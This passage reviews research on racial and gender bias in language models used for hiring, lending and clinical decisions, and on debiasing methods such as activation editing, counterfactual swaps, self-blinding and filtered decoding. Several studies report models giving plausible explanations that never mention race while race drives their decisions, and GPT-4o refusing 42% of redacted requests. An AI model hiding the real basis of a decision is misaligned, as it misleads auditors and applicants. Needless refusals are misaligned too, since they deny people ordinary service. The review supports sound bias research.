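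Instructing a model not to discriminate can do more harm when the model is small. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, scored racial bias on a scale from 0 to 50, where 0 means that equally qualified applicants of all four races get the same decision. Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its score in hiring decisions from 8.6 to 20.3. Telling it that this was very important lowered the score to 0, but only because the model then rejected every applicant. Llama 3.2 3B responded to most of the instructions by accepting almost everyone, and an auditor who measured only the gap between races would have counted both results as successes.

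### Stated reasons that leave out race and gender

A reviewer could catch a model that said it was rejecting someone because of race, but Karvonen and Marks found no such statements in the models' explanations when they searched conditions with clear gaps, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons at greater length before answering. In the 63 résumés where its decision had changed with the candidate's identity, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

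In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker with the same résumé. In both answers, it praised about 20 years of experience and raised concerns about a military background and the résumé's format, but it judged that the experience outweighed the concerns for Williams and not for Baker. As with the loan applications that differed only in religion, each explanation looks plausible on its own.

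Asking a model to explain its decision may not reduce the bias either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of résumés set in Singapore, asking for brief explanations made disparities slightly larger on average, although the effect varied by model and task. *DAIQ* (2025) also reports that telling models to abstain substantially reduced how often they guessed a user's demographics from a question. Models may still act on guesses they don't state.

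### Later audits of the same bias

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applicants whose names suggested different races. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back applicants with white-sounding names 2.1 points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no clear gap. Most newer models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

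This supports the direction of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found, but not their size. Gao and colleagues' prompts named the firm, the job and its location, but included no culture text or demand for top candidates, and they used short invented profiles instead of real résumés. Karvonen and Marks's larger gaps could come from the added details, the résumés or the choice of models. GPT-5.4-mini's result is encouraging, but earlier models also looked fair in simple tests.

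A model's preference can reverse when it makes a different decision about the same person. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. GPT-4o-mini's estimates were $899 higher for men when it played an ordinary recruiter. Describing the model as a senior expert with fairness training increased the gap in some models and reduced it in others. An employer that uses a model both to choose interviewees and to suggest pay needs to test both decisions.

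### Deleting the name, and the clues that remain

Hoffstedde and colleagues also used a filter to replace each name with a placeholder. The filter found every name, and the advantage for women almost disappeared. This was to be expected, because the male and female versions differed only in the name, so removing it made the prompts identical. The result shows that the name caused the gap in these documents, but not that removing names works on résumés with other clues to gender.

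The filter also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the redacted requests, apparently because the placeholder set off its safety training. An employer that adds such a filter should check that the model still scores everyone.

Real résumés contain many clues to race besides names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni technology network from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). With the Meta text, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, so this gap might not be entirely due to race. But the researchers removed most of it with an edit that targeted only race and was built without using colleges. This is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race.

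*Small Changes, Big Impact* found that disparities remained in anonymised résumés, where languages could reveal ethnicity and hobbies could reveal gender. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), earlier research also found that work biographies encode gender. Arcuschin and colleagues signalled race through membership of a historically Black fraternity.

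The words that describe a candidate can matter as much as the name. In Keita and colleagues' main test, male versions used words such as "decisive" and female versions used words such as "empathetic". To separate the effect of these words from the effect of identity (name, title and pronouns), the researchers combined each set of words with each identity on 300 résumés. Where they could detect an effect of identity, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap. The descriptive words accounted for the rest, which deleting the name would not have removed. Some of these words might be relevant to a job, though, since a phrase such as "business leader" indicates experience as well as gender.

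Deleting more of the details that hint at race or gender can also remove information the employer needs. An employer could replace a college's name with the degree and subject, but deleting Arabic from an interpreter's résumé would remove a qualification. The employer should also keep the protected attributes in a separate file that the model can't read, and use them to check for disparate impact.

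### Moving activations to a midpoint

An instruction leaves the model able to infer race and use it. Tripathy and Buckmann showed how little it can take to bring out that use. They had another model repeatedly revise the mortgage prompts, and it found wordings that produced significant bias against applicants with Black-sounding names without asking for a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks instead tried to stop the information from affecting the decision, using a method called affine concept editing. It works at each layer as follows:

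1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as Black and white people, and average the activations for each. Call the averages *m*₁ and *m*₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each number in the result by the amount that number usually varies (its standard deviation). This keeps numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons from dominating. Then scale the result to length 1 to get a direction, *u*.
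3. Measure how far each group's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint as the target:

   *b* = (*m*₁ · *u* + *m*₂ · *u*) ÷ 2.

4. While the model is in use, replace each activation *h* with

   *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose each activation were a single number and the group averages were 3 and −1, making the midpoint 1. An activation of 4 becomes 4 − (4 − 1) = 1, and an activation of −2 also becomes 1, so the later layers receive the same value for both. Setting both to zero would also make them equal, but 0 is closer to −1 than to 3, so the model might treat everyone somewhat like a member of the group that averages −1. In early trials, setting the direction to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

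The edit changes only the part of each activation that lies along *u*. For example, if an activation had two numbers and *u* pointed along the first, (4, 7) would become (1, 7). Karvonen and Marks made this correction for both race and gender at every layer and token. If the two directions overlap, applying both corrections together leaves the activation slightly off target along each direction.

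They built the directions from Tamkin and colleagues' short invented profiles and tested them on the real résumés. The table gives the results with the Meta text, calculated from the published acceptance rates and averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means a higher acceptance rate for Black or female candidates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap before | Race gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Points lost on MMLU |
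|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit worked far more consistently than any instruction in the study. Across all tests, the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked with the General Motors text and the top-10% requirement, and when a college was the only clue to the candidate's race.

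### What else the edit changed

Averaging over the four instructions makes the edit look more precise than it was, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 with another. In the college test, it favoured the Black colleges by 8.6 points with one instruction and the others by 4.5 with another. With about 220 decisions on each side, a few of these differences may be noise, but an employer would use one instruction, not the average of four. The edited models also still had the anti-bias instructions in their prompts, so the results show the combined effect of the edit and the instructions.

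Closing the gap between groups can raise or lower the share of candidates who get an interview. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B accepted 34% of white candidates and 46% of Black candidates. Afterwards it accepted 33% of both, so it reached equality almost entirely by accepting fewer Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B went from accepting 48% of white and 59% of Black candidates to accepting 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias. That can't fully explain Gemma-3 12B's result, because its new rate is higher than either group's old one.

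This is easier to see in the top-10% test, where Gemma-3 12B accepted 59% of candidates before the edit, already far more than the prompt asked for, and 74% after it. The midpoint between two groups' activations is evidently not neutral for the decision, possibly because the demographic direction overlaps with something the model uses to judge candidates. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that steering along an "expertise" direction changed hiring rates in all the models it tested. An employer would need to set the cut-off again after applying an edit.

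It would also need to check whether the model still picks good candidates. MMLU doesn't measure this, and the résumés didn't include a record of who was qualified. In the basic setting, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, but a model could accept the same number of people and choose different ones. Measuring the correlation with the original decisions, as Tamkin and colleagues did, would help.

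### Whether the edit would work elsewhere

Finding the directions with invented profiles was a demanding test, because Nguyen and Tan had reported that such edits transfer poorly. They searched Gemma 2B's activations for directions that encoded race and chose 500 of a possible 2,048. Replacing each applicant's values along these directions with an average over all races reduced the model's bias by 37% to 57%. The directions from university admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But changing the format of the admissions prompt, or stating race outright, could make the method fail, and transfer was weaker still in Llama 3.2 3B.

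Karvonen and Marks got better transfer with a single direction for each attribute. Their models were much larger, and they edited every layer, but neither study tested whether these differences explain the results. Anyone adopting the method should therefore retest it after changing the model or the prompt format.

A single direction may also miss some of the information about race or gender. Tripathy and Buckmann could not trace the racial difference in activations to specific features. They also found that in Gemma 3 12B, shifting white applicants' activations towards the Black average changed many decisions, while the opposite shift had much less effect on Black applicants. Qwen2.5 showed the reverse pattern. Moving both groups' activations an equal distance to a midpoint may therefore change decisions about one group more than the other, so the outcomes need checking as well as the activations.

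The edit covers only the attributes that its builder chose. Karvonen and Marks treated race as Black or white and gender as male or female. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. An edit for race and gender gives disabled candidates no direct protection. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little discrimination on average among freelancers on a European marketplace, but some effects for particular combinations of attributes. Separate corrections for race and for gender might not remove those effects.

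The later audits by Gao, Hoffstedde, Keita and their colleagues looked for bias but did not test this edit, so they are better evidence that models are biased than that the edit works. Karvonen and Marks could not apply it to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because those models' weights are closed. Customers of these models can redact race and gender from the application and test several instructions, or ask a second copy of the model that has not seen them.

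### When an attribute should count

In medicine, removing an attribute completely can be a mistake. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied how two Gemma-2 models represent race in hospital notes. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to words such as "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, including gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). It also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

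When the researchers increased this feature, the share of patients judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a corresponding feature for white patients had little effect. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. A clinic would want to remove an association like that but keep the knowledge that a condition is more common in some groups.

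Removing the feature reduced bias in a simple task. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the feature reduced it to 46%. In more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from hospital notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

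Ahsan and Wallace chose not to make the models blind to race. Whether race should matter depends on the question. Uterine fibroids are more common among Black women, so race is relevant when a doctor asks how common they are in different groups. But if the doctor asks whether a patient's notes contain evidence of fibroids, the answer should come from the notes. Sex and age are often relevant even to individual care, as when a symptom could be a complication of pregnancy. An edit that moves every activation to the midpoint between men and women removes information about sex whether or not it is relevant, so a hospital should not leave it on for every request.

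In hiring, people disagree about whether to correct a model's preference for groups that have faced discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues left that decision to companies, governments and other institutions, and described their own prompt instructions as a dial for adjusting the preference. Under Title VII, an American employer can't treat a preference for Black or female candidates as harmless. Disability can be legitimately relevant, for instance when an applicant asks for more time on a test. The software that arranges the test needs that information, but the model scoring the answers usually doesn't.

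A deployer can decide, for each task, which attributes the model may use, and apply deletions or edits only where it may not use them. The tests should cover both situations. A clinic, for example, needs pairs of patients who differ in race or sex, including some who should get the same treatment and some whose treatment should differ because of race or sex. A model that always gives both patients in a pair the same answer would pass the usual bias audit but could miss a dangerous pregnancy.

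## Comparing answers across groups while the system runs

A deployer can also leave race or sex in the file and check, for each person, whether it changes the answer. This builds the auditor's paired test into the live system. The software runs each application or patient record more than once and compares the results before anyone acts on them. The simplest versions need only a text interface, so they work with closed models, but every case takes extra computation.

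### Swapping the attribute

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Applying this definition strictly requires a causal model of everything that group membership affects, such as schooling and income. Live systems use a cruder test that changes only the group label or the name in the person's file.

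Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, turn this test into a correction by averaging the two scores. If *x* is the rest of the file and the attribute can be 0 or 1, the corrected score is

(*f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1)) ÷ 2.

Averaging the two versions' scores moves each by half the difference between them, so a score that the attribute doesn't affect stays the same. Across three kinds of ordinary classifier and three datasets, averaging reduced the gap between groups' rates of favourable predictions by up to 38% and kept accuracy within 0.5 percentage points of the original. Arévalo and Oliva did not test language models, which may return only a yes or a no. In that case, the software would have to request a numerical score, or run each version several times and use the share of yes answers.

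Suppose an employer interviews anyone who scores at least 60, and a model gives the same résumé 66 under a man's name and 56 under a woman's. If the software uses the average, 61, the candidate gets an interview under either name. Alternatively, the software can send the résumé to a recruiter because one version passes and the other fails.

Now suppose the woman captained a women's football team and an equally qualified man captained a men's team. The model takes 8 points off her score for captaining a women's team.

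| Team on the résumé | Score with a man's name | Score with a woman's name | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's | 66 | 56 | 61 |
| Women's | 58 | 48 | 53 |

If the software swaps only the name, it compares scores within a row. The man averages 61 and gets an interview, while the woman averages 53 and does not. Sending a résumé to a recruiter when its two versions get different decisions doesn't help her, because both versions of hers score below 60. Swapping the name and the team together would compare 66 with 48 and expose the problem. But both candidates would then average 57 and be rejected if the employer used the average, so it would have to reconsider the cut-off.

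Arévalo and Oliva acknowledge that proxies can preserve a gap. They prove that averaging makes the score independent of the attribute only if the rest of the file is unrelated to it. They also state that the remaining gap between groups with the same true outcome is at most half the average change that the swap causes. This limit can't hold in general. A model that doesn't use an applicant's sex but lowers the scores of applicants whose files mention women's teams would show no change under the swap. The limit would then be zero, yet the model would still score equally qualified men and women differently. A lender should therefore not rely on the limit to show that its model is fair.

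### Sending disagreements to a person

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) tested the review version on a simple statistical scorer built from census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for selection. The software replaced each applicant's sex, race and age group with those of an advantaged group and scored the applicant again. One woman over 40 from a racial minority failed with a score of 28.1, but passed with 66.3 after those three details were replaced.

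Replacing the details changed 8.0% of 14,653 decisions, and 0.9% were rejections that would have become acceptances. Reviewers who looked at the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would have found 55% of these rejected applicants, compared with 6% if they had chosen whom to review by group. This comparison is partly circular because Barach defines a harmed applicant by the same swap that the software performs, so the software could list all of them. The result doesn't show that a recruiter would judge those rejections unfair.

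Reversing every flagged decision raised women's selection rate from 8% to 45% of men's, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which count as merit in the scoring but also differ between groups.

Language models add false alarms because their answers also vary for reasons unrelated to a person's group. A hospital using the least consistent model in the emergency triage audit would have to review nearly half its patients. As a control, Young and Matthews replaced a first name with another from the same sex and racial group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. If that change alters as many decisions as changing the patient's sex, the disagreements are weak evidence of sex bias.

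Counting only changed decisions can also miss a bias that shifts scores but has not yet moved anyone across the cut-off. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which studies models that grade call-centre staff, therefore measures the average difference in scores as well as the flip rate.

### Asking a copy that has not seen the attribute

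In self-blinding, a model sends a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of itself and reads the copy's answer before deciding. Christian and Mazor tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They adapted 65 yes-or-no decisions from Tamkin and colleagues' set and wrote each one for two genders and four races, making 520 prompts. They also wrote a blind version of each decision that omitted race and gender and used "they" as the pronoun.

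The researchers first tested whether instructions could make the models answer as if they had seen the blind version. The table gives the average distance between each answer and the blind one, in log odds of a yes. A distance of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of a yes to 79% or 21%.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
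| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Redacted text added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the differences between groups, and adding the redacted text left no significant difference between them. But all four approaches moved the answers further from the blind answers, often towards yes. A lender that measured only the gap between groups could miss a large change in how many loans the model approved.

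Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for calling a fresh copy of themselves. GPT-4.1 used it in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when told to answer as if it did not know them. The figures for Qwen were 30% and 8%. When told not to discriminate, neither model used the tool in more than 1% of cases. Some redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls under the first instruction and 18% under the second. Qwen left them in 78% and 65%.

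The favourable result comes from a separate test in which the researchers supplied a correct redaction and the copy's answer. Both models mostly followed the copy. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than with no instruction, and showed no significant bias for or against any group. Because the models did not reliably redact the case or call the copy themselves, a deployer should have its own software do both every time.

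Once the software does this, it could simply use the blind answer. Keeping the model that has seen the full file makes sense when the attribute may matter, as with a possible complication of pregnancy. If that model overrides the blind copy, a clinician can examine the record of their disagreement. But some overrides will be unjustified. When Christian and Mazor asked GPT-4.1 to settle disputes between the user and another person, it accepted the blind copy's verdict 83% of the time when the verdict favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

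The scenarios were also short, so removing race and gender left few other clues to either. A copy that reads a full résumé could still infer them from a college or a football team.

### Comparing predictions word by word

Self-blinding compares finished answers, while *COFT* (Chain of Fair Thought; Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) compares predictions at every token, including those in the model's written reasoning. An earlier method, from *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models* (2023), compared the predictions for one group with those for others. If the model associated "doctor" with "man", the method would make "doctor" more likely after "woman". COFT masks the group instead, because swapping in another identity would bring in that identity's associations.

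1. The software finds the sensitive words in the prompt and replaces them with a neutral placeholder of the same length in tokens.
2. At each step, the model predicts the next token from the original prompt and from the masked one. Both predictions use the same text written so far.
3. The software blends the token scores:

   blended score = (1 − *λ*) × original score + *λ* × masked score,

   where *λ* sets the strength. The researchers chose about 0.6.
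4. It keeps only tokens whose probability is above a threshold in both the blended and the masked predictions, and draws the next token from those. If no token qualifies, it takes the most likely one from the blend.

Suppose a model is about to write "deny" or "approve" on a loan application. The probability of "deny" is 60% with the applicant's race visible and 30% with it masked. Blending the two predictions at a strength of 0.6 gives "deny" a probability of about 41%. Two applicants who differ only in the masked words share the same masked prediction, so blending reduces the log-odds difference between them to 40% of its original size. Because the masked run also includes the text written so far, a phrase such as "as a single mother, she" would reveal what the placeholder was hiding.

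The researchers set the threshold using calibration text, much as in conformal factuality, so that the remaining tokens include the actual next token at least 90% of the time on average, provided that new text resembles the calibration text. This limits how often the filter discards the right token, but does not ensure that two applicants get the same decision. The guarantee also covers only single steps. If the 10% risks are added up, the bound on the total risk reaches 100% at ten tokens, so it gives no assurance for passages of that length or longer.

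Fayyazi and colleagues tested COFT on six open-weight models and give detailed results for LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They report that it reduced bias by 20% to 40% relative to the strongest rival, a method that filters tokens without a masked prompt. The published scores for these two models show smaller reductions, about 12% to 29% on the five tests where a lower score is better. Some of the LLaMA-2-13B results are below.

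| Test | Ordinary decoding | Strongest rival | COFT | Reduction against rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased answers on BBQ | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 26% |
| Gap in hiring rates | 0.184 | 0.141 | 0.118 | 16% |
| Gap in predicted reoffending | 0.161 | 0.136 | 0.119 | 13% |

The improvement was consistent, but a gap of almost 12 percentage points remained in hiring. Blending reduced bias more than filtering did. LLaMA-2-13B's average bias score was 0.149 with blending alone, 0.171 with filtering alone and 0.129 with both. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only slightly, from 47.9% to 47.5%, and the model wrote only about 10% more slowly because the two predictions could run in parallel.

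COFT requires access to the token scores at every step, so it can't work through a text-only interface. It also acts only on words or proxies that a person or a detector has marked as sensitive. If neither marks a mention of the women's football team, the mention appears in both prompts and keeps its full effect.

### Whether reasoning reduces bias

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) used word associations to test whether letting a model reason before it answers is enough to keep stereotypes out of its decisions. For example, a model had to pair each of several words about careers and families with either "Ben" or "Julia". A score of 1 means that every pairing followed the stereotype, 0 means no overall tendency, and −1 means that every pairing went against it. The test covered 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs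 for each.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The changes for Gemini and Llama could be due to chance. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of the drop. The Claude result is cleaner evidence because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off.

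Apsel and Jones had expected reasoning to weaken learned associations in general, so they repeated the test with neutral words that often appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". They found no similar reduction. Perhaps reasoning helps some models detect a familiar stereotype and apply their training on how to handle it. This would fit the results by topic, where associations between race and guilt fell most and those involving skin tone hardly changed. The test doesn't show whether the models would make fairer decisions about real applicants.

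Studies using BBQ are less encouraging. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025) found that reasoning models answered more accurately but were no less biased, and that OpenAI's o1 was more prone to bias than GPT-4o. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared ordinary chat models with related models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair, the reasoning model did better when the text contained the answer, with an accuracy of 95.4% against the chat model's 89.7% and a bias score of 1.2% against 3.7%. It did worse when the text did not contain the answer, with an accuracy of 91.7% against 98.7% and a bias score of 5.2% against 1.0%. The models in each pair were trained differently, so reasoning at the time of use may not be the only cause of these differences.

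These results suggest that reasoning helps a model use evidence that is present, but can also lead it to an unsupported answer when evidence is missing. They are compatible with Karvonen and Marks's finding that a sentence or two of reasoning narrowed racial gaps in hiring, since a résumé contains much evidence. A deployer should test its own model with reasoning on and off, and include cases where the file has too little evidence to decide.

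### Discarding suspect reasoning

In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of reasoning that lead to stereotyped answers. They used a language model to label 250,976 pieces of reasoning that three models had written for BBQ questions. The strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer was overthinking, or excessive doubt, such as returning to the same options more than three times. Unsupported assumptions about a group did not significantly predict stereotyped answers overall, though they mattered in ambiguous questions. A filter that searches only for offensive language would therefore miss much of the reasoning behind stereotyped answers.

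To reduce bias, the researchers had a model answer each question eight times. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, discarded answers whose reasoning looked likely to lead to bias, and the software took a majority vote among the rest. The table shows the share of all answers that were both wrong and stereotyped, with overall accuracy in brackets.

| Model | One answer | Vote among all eight | Vote after filtering |
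|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% (85.5%) | 2.6% (90.0%) | 1.7% (90.7%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% (89.5%) | 4.0% (90.0%) | 2.6% (91.2%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% (65.6%) | 16.5% (69.1%) | 11.4% (75.1%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.4% (66.3%) | 12.4% (72.6%) | 7.4% (77.3%) |

Voting alone did little for three of the four models. A learned stereotype can appear in most of a model's eight answers, just as a learned factual error can. Filtering helped more, but the judge was a much larger model than the ones it checked, so some of the improvement may have come from its better grasp of the questions. The researchers also used BBQ both to develop their warning signs and to test the filter. The method requires eight answers, eight checks and access to the written reasoning, which some vendors hide.

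An alternative that needs less computation is to tell the model to beware of bias and use only the supplied text. With Qwen3-14B, this instruction cut errors on ambiguous questions from 1.30% to 0.16%. But on questions where the text gave the answer, it raised errors from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because the model answered "unknown".

### Revising the answer or consulting other models

In self-revision, the model answers once, then receives its own answer with instructions for removing bias. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) bases the instructions on five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. In one, the model identifies a stereotype, imagines someone who contradicts it and adds concrete details about that person.

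The researchers tested these techniques with two test-time methods, the prompt and a second pass, and through fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Revision without fine-tuning had the best average rank across five bias tests on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B. On Llama-3.1-8B, combining revision with fine-tuning gave the best results. Revision took 2.01 to 2.03 times as long as generating a single answer.

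The benefit was less clear in free text. Among 6,000 continuations of prompts about different groups, revision only lowered the share that portrayed people negatively from 10.7% to 10.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Putting the instructions in the original prompt lowered it to 5.6% in a single pass. Revision also raised the share of positive portrayals from 45.5% to 65.5%, mostly by replacing neutral ones. That shift would be a fault in a reference letter or a patient's notes, which should describe the person accurately.

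A model revising its own work may keep a stereotype it fails to detect. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) instead combined models from a pool of more than 50, using another model, called a router, to select which ones to use for each question. The researchers fine-tuned the router but not the answering models.

The amount of bias depended heavily on how the models worked together. Passing an answer down a chain could make bias worse, because later models built on earlier mistakes. Independent votes gave a steady improvement. Debate often produced the lowest bias scores but needed about 27 times as much computation as one model. In a committee, one model collected the others' answers, drafted a joint answer and submitted it for their approval. A committee of seven reduced the bias score for age from 0.25 to 0.10 with less computation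 than debate.

Du and colleagues used only ambiguous BBQ questions. A committee would therefore still have scored well if it had become too cautious to use clear evidence, as Qwen3-14B did under the warning about bias.

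## Choosing and combining methods, and what they break

Researchers usually test a method on the failure it targets, plus a few general tests to see whether anything else got worse. A deployer worried about both hallucination and discrimination also needs to know how reducing one affects the other. Si and colleagues measured this by running eight methods on the same four open-weight models with the same tests. No method or combination of methods improved safety and truthfulness and also reduced bias without side effects.

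### Eight methods on four models

The models were Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and LLaMA3-70B, all chat versions from 2023 or 2024. Si and colleagues limited the comparison to methods that need no gradient calculations, the main computation in training.

- Four methods changed the prompt. One was the standard safety prompt for LLaMA 2. SAGE has the model judge whether a request is safe before answering, Goal Prioritization puts safety ahead of helpfulness and gives examples, and Intention Analysis asks the model to work out the user's purpose first.
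- Two edited activations. One added a steering vector, aimed either at refusal or at sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other was spectral editing, in one version for truthfulness and one for bias.
- Two changed token scores. These were DoLa, which compares late layers with early ones, and ROSE, which compares two prompts.

Safety was the share of harmful requests the model refused. To count as truthful on a TruthfulQA question, the model had to give the true answer a higher probability than any false one. The researchers measured bias by accuracy on up to 1,000 BBQ questions, and checked for side effects with MMLU, the general-knowledge test, and with harmless requests that sound harmful. Another model rated open-ended answers from 1 to 10.

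The comparison didn't include retrieval, checking against outside sources or rules for declining to answer, so its main finding doesn't cover methods that bring in new evidence.

### ROSE raised one score and lowered the other

In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) introduced ROSE to make models safer. At each step the model predicts the next token twice, once with a prompt asking for responsible behaviour and once with a "reverse" prompt asking for the opposite. The software then computes

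new score = score with the ordinary prompt − *α* × score with the reverse prompt,

where *α* sets the strength.

Suppose a patient asks whether to take a double dose after missing one. With the ordinary prompt, "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 1.5. With the reverse prompt, "Yes" scores 3.0 and "No" scores 0.5. At a strength of 0.5, the new scores are 0.5 for "Yes" and 1.25 for "No". Counting only these two words, the probability of "No" rises from 38% to 68%.

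The table gives Si and colleagues' results before and after adding ROSE.

| Model | TruthfulQA | BBQ accuracy | MMLU | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.7% → 56.1% | 86.7% → 67.7% | 55.6% → 52.4% | 8.18 → 7.16 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 31.5% → 34.8% | 46.1% → 42.2% | 23.7% → 22.3% | 6.96 → 6.68 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 30.7% → 44.8% | 83.7% → 68.6% | 45.4% → 28.5% | 7.50 → 7.81 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 41.1% → 53.1% | 94.8% → 86.7% | 63.8% → 48.8% | 8.95 → 8.29 |

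ROSE raised the truthfulness score and lowered the BBQ score on every model. For LLaMA3-70B, the TruthfulQA score rose by 12 points, but BBQ errors also rose, from 52 to 133 per 1,000 questions. Neither change is likely to be due to chance.

Si and colleagues suspect that the reverse prompt seldom brings out biased answers, which leaves little bias to subtract. ROSE was designed to improve safety, but LLaMA3-70B refused 88% of harmful requests without it and only 70% with it. Si and colleagues offer a similar explanation for this drop.

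Zhong and colleagues reported that general ability stayed steady or improved, but they tested older models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Their procedure also lacks the common rule that excludes very unlikely tokens, so it can promote a word that isn't an answer at all.

### Whether a lower BBQ score means more prejudice

A model can get a BBQ question wrong by following a stereotype, going against one, answering "can't tell" when the text gives the answer, or writing something that matches none of the options. Si and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which doesn't separate these errors.

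Goal Prioritization cut LLaMA3-70B's MMLU score from 63.8% to 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yet the model's conversation rating rose from 8.95 to 9.30, which would be unlikely if it had lost its knowledge. More likely, the long safety prompt disrupted how the model answered short test questions, which the researchers gave it in a bare "Q: A:" format. Five combinations of model and prompt scored exactly 22.0%, as they would if the model chose the same letter every time and that letter was correct for 22% of the questions.

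The same prompt lowered LLaMA3-70B's BBQ accuracy from 94.8% to 65.5%. Given the MMLU results, this is weak evidence that the model became more prejudiced. LLaMA2-7B's results are even harder to interpret because the model scored at chance on MMLU even without any method.

ROSE may have lowered BBQ scores for different reasons in different models. LLaMA3-70B lost 15 points on MMLU and 8 on BBQ, so a general disruption of its answering could explain the whole BBQ loss. Mistral-7B lost only 3 points on MMLU but 19 on BBQ, which general disruption doesn't easily explain. Mistral-7B may have relied more on stereotypes, or it may have become too cautious, as Qwen3-14B did when its prompt warned about bias. A deployer can find out which by counting stereotyped answers and overcautious answers separately.

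The gains on TruthfulQA are also uncertain. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell many of the correct answers from the incorrect ones using six surface features of the wording. A method can therefore improve its score by favouring a certain style. ROSE subtracts the preferences of a deliberately irresponsible prompt, so it may favour cautious-sounding answers as well as true ones.

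### Settings that did not transfer

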